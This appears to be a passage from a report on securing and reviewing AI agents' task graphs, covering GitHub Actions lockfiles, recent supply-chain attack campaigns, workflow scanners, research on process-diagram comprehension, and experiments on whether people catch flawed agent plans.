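In October 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced workflow lockfiles, on the grounds that tags and branches can move after a review. A lockfile records the commit for every action a workflow uses, including actions inside other actions. The workflow can keep its readable tags, but each run uses the recorded commits. re_taro_ (2026), in *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか*, a developer's blog post, shows which fields an entry has. For the scan action in the example, an entry might look like this, with invented numbers and a shortened hash:

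```yaml
'example-org/scan@v2':
  ref: 'v2'
  commit: 'sha1-7c41e9...'
  owner_id: 1001
  repo_id: 2002
```

The workflow still runs the commit in the third line even if somebody moves the v2 tag. A reviewer of the tj-actions pipeline could have seen in such a file that reviewdog/action-setup was a dependency, although it didn't appear in the graph.

Locked commits must also be on a branch of the project's own repository, according to The Hacker News, which makes it harder to pass off a commit from a fork as the project's own. The rule would probably have rejected the commits behind Trivy's moved tags too, since the attackers hadn't pushed them to a branch. But it wouldn't stop an attacker with write access who first pushes malicious code to a branch.

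Lockfiles make it slightly harder for reviewers to tell whether a workflow is protected. *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026) shows a workflow that named actions/checkout by its hash before the lockfile was added and by "v7.0.1" afterwards. The new line is easier to read, but it looks exactly like an unprotected one because the protection is in a separate file. That file protects only the workflows that the developer has added to it. Administrators can close this gap by requiring lockfiles for every workflow.

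A workflow with a lockfile runs the code that somebody locked, whether or not anyone reviewed it. A developer can lock dozens of actions with one command and never open their code. GitHub promised in an earlier plan for the feature that every workflow would execute "exactly what was reviewed", but at the general release on 28 October, it warned that a lockfile doesn't determine whether a dependency is safe.

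### Limiting what a step can reach

Least privilege, which means giving each step only the access it needs, limits the damage if malicious code gets past the earlier defences. Microsoft recommends minimal permissions for the token that GitHub gives each workflow, and advises against giving secrets to steps that don't need them.

How the graph divides steps into jobs affects which code can reach the publishing key. In the example, scan and publish are separate jobs on separate machines, so the company can give the key only to the publish job. If one job did both, the scan action would run on the same machine as the key and might be able to read it. A reviewer can therefore ask for a job to be split even if its steps are already in the right order. Some risk remains in the example because the publish job also runs actions/checkout, another outside action, on the machine that has the key.

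Least privilege doesn't make a step's results trustworthy. A malicious scan action without access to any secrets could still report that a vulnerable version is safe. Many workflows also don't follow least privilege. Fares and colleagues checked 54 workflows from large technology companies by hand and found excessive permissions in 31.

### What scanners can find

Static scanners search a workflow's text for known weaknesses before it runs. Fares and colleagues found 330 unpinned dependencies in 45 of the same 54 workflows, then compared five scanners that look for this weakness.

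| Scanner | Unpinned dependencies found | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| scorecard | 98% | 89% |
| scharf | 90% | 99% |
| pinny | 87% | 99% |
| frizbee | 73% | 100% |
| zizmor | 14% | 100% |

Zizmor has the broadest coverage of the scanners, with rules for all ten kinds of weakness in the study, but it did worst on unpinned dependencies, missing about six in seven with its default settings. Frizbee ignores actions that a workflow takes from a branch called main or master, which is odd because such a branch usually changes more often than a tag. These figures come from mid-2025 versions of the scanners, and newer versions may do better.

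Even a perfect scanner of workflow text could warn only that a tag might move, because the text is the same before and after an attack. Scanners from before October 2026 also have no rules for lockfiles, so they would probably flag a locked action as unpinned.

### Attacks that change the graph itself

In October 2026, attackers used stolen accounts to add their own steps to other people's pipelines. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) describes the campaign, called GhostAction. The attackers used more than 500 accounts to add a malicious workflow to tens of thousands of repositories within a few days of 7 October. They gave the workflow a harmless name, such as "Security Audit", and pushed it straight to the main branch under the owner's identity. They used one developer's account to change 318 repositories in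 16 minutes.

A second campaign, wfx-loot, followed in November, probably by different attackers. Researchers at the security company Aikido counted 4,837 stolen accounts, which the attackers used to test their access to 61,764 repositories (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*). The malicious code ran in more than 1,800 of these. The attackers put it in an existing workflow or a new one, reversed the change within a minute, and deleted the run and its logs. Often the only trace left was a missing number in the list of runs.

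These attacks differ from the moved tags in what a reviewer could have seen.

| | Moved tag | Workflow added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the graph | Unchanged | Changed |
| Could a review of the text find it? | No | Yes, but only if it takes place before the run |
| Does pinning or locking existing steps help? | Yes | No |

A reviewer could easily have questioned a new "Security Audit" workflow, but the stolen accounts had write access to the repositories, so the attackers could skip review. Some projects protect their main branch by accepting only changes that pass automated checks, but the wfx-loot attackers forged passing results. Approval from a second person with a separate account would be harder to forge.

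Reviewing the file the next day wouldn't have helped against wfx-loot either, because by then the file contained the approved graph again. A better safeguard is to have the engine compare the graph with the approved version immediately before each run, and to store the approved version and the logs where the account that edits the workflow can't change them.

### Outside tools in agents' graphs

The Trivy campaign also reached software that agents use. On 24 March 2026, five days after the tags moved, Microsoft saw it spread to LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call language models from many providers. In one malicious version, the added code ran every time Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. An agent could therefore have been affected even if its task graph didn't mention the library. A team would have needed a lockfile for everything installed on the machine, in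 addition to pinning the steps named in the graph.

Some agents run directly on GitHub Actions as "agentic workflows". In March 2026, according to GitHub's *actions Archives*, the company began showing each workflow's written configuration in the run summary. This helps a reviewer notice if someone has changed the instructions, as in the autumn campaigns. It wouldn't reveal a moved tag, since the configuration would look the same.

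An agent's graph usually identifies its tools even less precisely than a pipeline does. The refund step in the account-closing graph might identify its tool only as "refund", without an owner or version. Agentproof identifies tools by name, so it would return the same result even if somebody replaced the code behind that name.

If the refund tool is an installed package, the company can pin it and lock its dependencies. If the tool is a remote service, the company has no code to hash, and the provider can change the service between runs. The company can still limit the tool's credentials. A refund tool that can book payments only up to the customer's balance, and has no access to the customer's record, can't erase that record even if an attacker takes over the service.

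## How well do people understand process diagrams?

How reliably a person can approve an agent's graph depends on how well they understand it. Most research on how people read such graphs concerns business process diagrams. Researchers have studied which features make these diagrams hard to understand and which are associated with errors.

### Measures of difficulty

A process diagram usually contains steps, a start, an end, and connectors, which are symbols that show where paths split or join. An AND connector uses all its branches, an XOR connector uses exactly one, and an OR connector uses one or more.

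Let N be the set of all these elements, A the set of arrows and C the set of connectors. The common measures are:

- size, |N|
- density, |A| / (|N| · (|N| − 1)), the share of all possible arrows that the diagram contains
- average connector degree, (1/|C|) · Σ d(c), where d(c) is the number of arrows into and out of connector c
- nesting depth, which has several definitions (a simple one for diagrams without loops is the largest number of splits minus joins on any path from the start to a step)
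- control-flow complexity, proposed by Jorge Cardoso, which adds 1 for every AND split, n for every XOR split with n branches, and 2ⁿ − 1 for every OR split with n branches

The last measure counts the outcomes a reader must consider at each split. An OR split with three branches adds 7 because a run can take any one, any two or all three. LangGraph's routing functions can return several next steps, so they may create OR splits. Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst (2009), in *Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)*, note that Cardoso found that this measure correlated with how complex people thought a diagram was.

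The table shows the measures for three versions of the account-closing job. In the versions with a refusal, the manager's decision is one step, followed by an XOR split that leads to either delete or undo. In the faulty version, the manager can decide before the export finishes, while in the repaired version the decision waits for both the export and the refund.

| Measure | No refusal | Refusal, faulty | Refusal, repaired |
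|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Arrows | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Density | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average connector degree | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nesting depth | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Control-flow complexity | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Only the nesting depth distinguishes the faulty version from the repaired one. It is higher in the faulty version because the choice begins before the parallel branches have rejoined. A high nesting depth doesn't prove a fault, so a soundness check is still necessary.

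Adding the refusal lowers the diagram's density, although it makes the diagram harder to follow. The number of possible arrows grows roughly with the square of the diagram's size, so density is useful mainly for comparing diagrams of similar size. None of the measures reflects how often a step runs, so a "close account" step that runs for 500 customers still counts as one element.

### What affects readers

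Researchers usually measure understanding by counting how many questions about a diagram people answer correctly (Figl and Laue, 2011, *Cognitive Complexity in Business Process Modeling*). For the account-closing job, a suitable question would be whether the agent can still save a copy of the data after the manager has refused.

Mendling and colleagues describe a questionnaire filled in by 73 students at universities in Eindhoven, Madeira and Vienna. The students had more trouble understanding diagrams with more OR joins and a higher average connector degree. OR joins are awkward because the reader has to work out which branches have yet to arrive. The results are correlations, so they don't show how much redrawing a particular diagram would help a reader.

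Students with longer training in process modelling also did better, especially if the training had covered deadlocks and the matching of splits with joins. General knowledge of modelling helps more than familiarity with a particular notation, according to Column 2's *Process model comprehension*, a blog report on a conference talk. (Reijers and Mendling later published a longer study of such influences, *A Study Into the Factors That Influence the Understandability* (2011).) A company choosing reviewers should therefore probably value practice in finding deadlocks above experience with one agent framework, though the reviewers still have to learn the framework's starting rule.

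Notation may also affect how well people understand a diagram. One study that Mendling and colleagues cite found event-driven process chains, which have separate symbols for connectors, easier to understand than Petri nets. Many drawings of agents' graphs have only boxes and arrows. Adding an AND symbol before the delete step would show the reader that it waits for both the export and the approval, if the engine follows the same rule.

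### What predicts errors

Mendling and colleagues also draw on two statistical studies of existing diagrams. One used the SAP reference model, and the other used 2,000 models from industry. In both, the researchers checked each diagram for a form of soundness and looked for features that predicted a failure. Size and complexity were important predictors. Errors were also more common in diagrams with:

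- many arrows into or out of an element
- several start or end events
- splits without a matching join
- OR connectors

A reviewer with a hundred workflows to read could use these features to decide which to examine first. The features are less reliable as a guide to repairs, because large diagrams often describe complicated jobs, and the complexity of the job may be what causes the errors. The studies also counted only faults in the control flow, so they would not have counted a missing approval.

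### The seven guidelines

From this research, Mendling and colleagues derived seven guidelines for drawing process diagrams. They then asked 21 professional modellers to rank the guidelines by how much each could improve understanding, with 1 as the best rank.

| Guideline | Research behind it | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Match every split with a join of the same type | Questionnaire, error statistics | 2.8 |
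| Split up a diagram with more than 50 elements | Error statistics | 3.5 |
| Use as few elements as possible | Questionnaire, error statistics | 3.8 |
| Label steps with a verb and an object | Labelling experiment | 4.0 |
| Keep the number of arrows per element low | Questionnaire, error statistics | 4.1 |
| Use one start and one end | Error statistics | 4.8 |
| Avoid OR connectors | Questionnaire, error statistics | 5.0 |

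Some research therefore supports each of the seven guidelines, and only their order of priority comes from expert opinion. The modellers who ranked them had five years' experience on average, but there were few of them, and their ranking doesn't always match the research. They put the advice on OR connectors last, even though the questionnaire had linked OR joins to poorer understanding.

In the labelling experiment, 29 postgraduate students found labels such as "send letter" less ambiguous and more useful than labels such as "letter sending". In the account-closing graph, "delete customer record" would be better than "delete", because a reviewer would otherwise have to guess what the agent will erase.

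Mendling and colleagues tried the guidelines on a Dutch government agency's diagram for handling complaints. The original had three starts, two ends, an OR join, and a connector with six arrows. The new version had 31 elements instead of 37 and allowed the same behaviour. Some of the guidelines conflicted, because dividing the six-arrow connector into two simpler ones added an element, as did matching the splits with joins. The net reduction came mostly from removing events that gave no new information.

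Following the guidelines can also make a job slower. The repaired refusal branch has matching splits and joins, but it takes three minutes longer than the other sound repair. In that other repair, only undo waits for the export, and the splits and joins don't match. A company may reasonably accept the delay to get a diagram that its reviewers are less likely to misread.

Mendling and colleagues point out that the guidelines apply only to a diagram's form, not its content. If somebody removed the approval from the account-closing diagram, the diagram would have fewer elements and still satisfy the other six guidelines.

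### Splitting a large diagram

The threshold is 50 elements because diagrams with more than that tended to have an error probability above 50%. Column 2's author and Hajo Reijers, who co-wrote the guidelines, both thought the limit should be lower, perhaps 20 to 30 elements, although the research showed a clear advantage at 50.

These element counts include connectors and events as well as steps. The account-closing diagram with a refusal has 13 elements, of which seven are steps. At that ratio, a diagram with 50 elements would have about 27 steps, and one with 20 to 30 elements would have about 11 to 16.

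The threshold doesn't show that splitting a diagram reduces errors. Suppose a diagram with 50 elements had a 50% chance of at least one error, and each element had the same independent chance of being wrong, about 1.4%. If the diagram were split into two halves, each half would have a 29% chance of an error, but the chance of an error somewhere in the two would still be 50%. Splitting reduces errors only if people make fewer mistakes per element in small diagrams, or find a larger share of those mistakes when they check.

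Splitting a diagram into smaller ones can also create faults where they connect. Chen and colleagues found workflows that contained a smaller workflow but never connected its input. Mendling and colleagues recommend moving parts with a single entry and a single exit into their own diagrams, which leaves only two connections to check for each.

A reviewer also has to open the smaller diagrams. If fetch, export, refund, approve and delete are all inside one box called "close account", the outer diagram looks the same with or without the approval. For an agent's graph, it would be safer to keep irreversible steps and their approvals in the outer diagram, even if that makes it larger.

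### Do people notice flawed plans?

Experiments on agents' plans are newer, and most present the plans as text. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The agent, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, presented its plan as a numbered list and then carried it out in a simulation. The plans for three tasks were good, and the other three contained mistakes that the language model had made itself.

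Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent during the run, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 who couldn't intervene.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
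| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones, so their trust barely depended on a plan's quality. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people.

The currency task is the clearest case of undue trust. The task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. Trust was more reasonable for the credit card bill because the flawed plan usually worked. For the trip, the plan was good, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correcting the agent during the run raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

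Editing the plans helped little and sometimes made them worse. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Experts had rated the currency plan 2 out of 5. After editing, its average rating was about 2.3, and 10% to 13% of the runs succeeded. Editing lowered the ratings of the three good plans from 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating when they had to edit plans.

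A good plan therefore needs another check after a person has edited it. However, the participants in this study had little at stake, since they earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. An employee responsible for real payments might take more care.

### Questions that make reviewers think

One way to encourage more careful reading is to ask reviewers a question about the plan before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Each task came with a text plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers had planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or a set of irrelevant steps.

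One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The researchers then read the participants' written feedback to see whether they had noticed the error.

People gave accurate feedback less often when the plan contained an error than when it didn't. Those who had answered the question about assumptions were the least likely to accept a flawed plan, and those who had answered the "what if" question were the most likely. The difference was small (Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.19), and neither group differed significantly from people who had answered no question. Yet participants considered the "what if" question more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing such questions.

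The results reversed in a second analysis that accounted for differences between people and tasks. The question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no question, and accuracy was higher for the flawed plans. If the analysis had swapped right and wrong answers, that would explain both reversals. As it stands, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

### Plans shown as graphs

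Only one of these studies uses graphs. It is by a different team, He and colleagues, whose prototype shows an agent's plan as a DAG. Each of the 13 participants repaired eight plans, four with basic editing tools and four with additional tools that could, for example, merge or split steps automatically.

Participants reached the right final answer in 71% of the tasks with the basic tools and 64% with the additional ones, a difference of only about four tasks out of the 52 for each set. The finished plans contained nearly all the essential steps (on average 2.9 and 2.8 out of 3), so many of the wrong answers must have come from plans that looked almost complete. The additional tools made editing feel easier but did not improve the plans. He and colleagues conclude that checking changes and fitting them into the rest of the plan is a bigger obstacle than making them. They recommend showing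 users how a revision would alter the steps and arrows before it takes effect.

The study measured final answers and finished plans, but not how many of the original errors people noticed. It also had no group that received the same plans as text. So none of the three studies shows whether a graph helps people find a missing dependency. The results also can't be compared directly, because the 13 people who used the graph worked at an industrial research laboratory and the other participants came from the general public.

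Reviewers at work may also see far fewer flawed plans than the participants did. In a separate test by He and colleagues, three models each wrote 200 plans. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read, GPT-4o mini produced 28 faulty ones, and GPT-5 mini produced only five. Most of the faults were wrong connections between steps or mismatched inputs and outputs, while the overall logic was usually sound. At GPT-5 mini's rate, a reviewer would see about 39 good plans for every faulty one, and could easily start approving plans out of habit.

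A company can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a plan with a known fault, such as the account-closing graph without the arrow from approve to delete, and making sure the plan can't run. If half the reviewers received the plan as a graph and half as text, the company would also learn which form works better for its staff.
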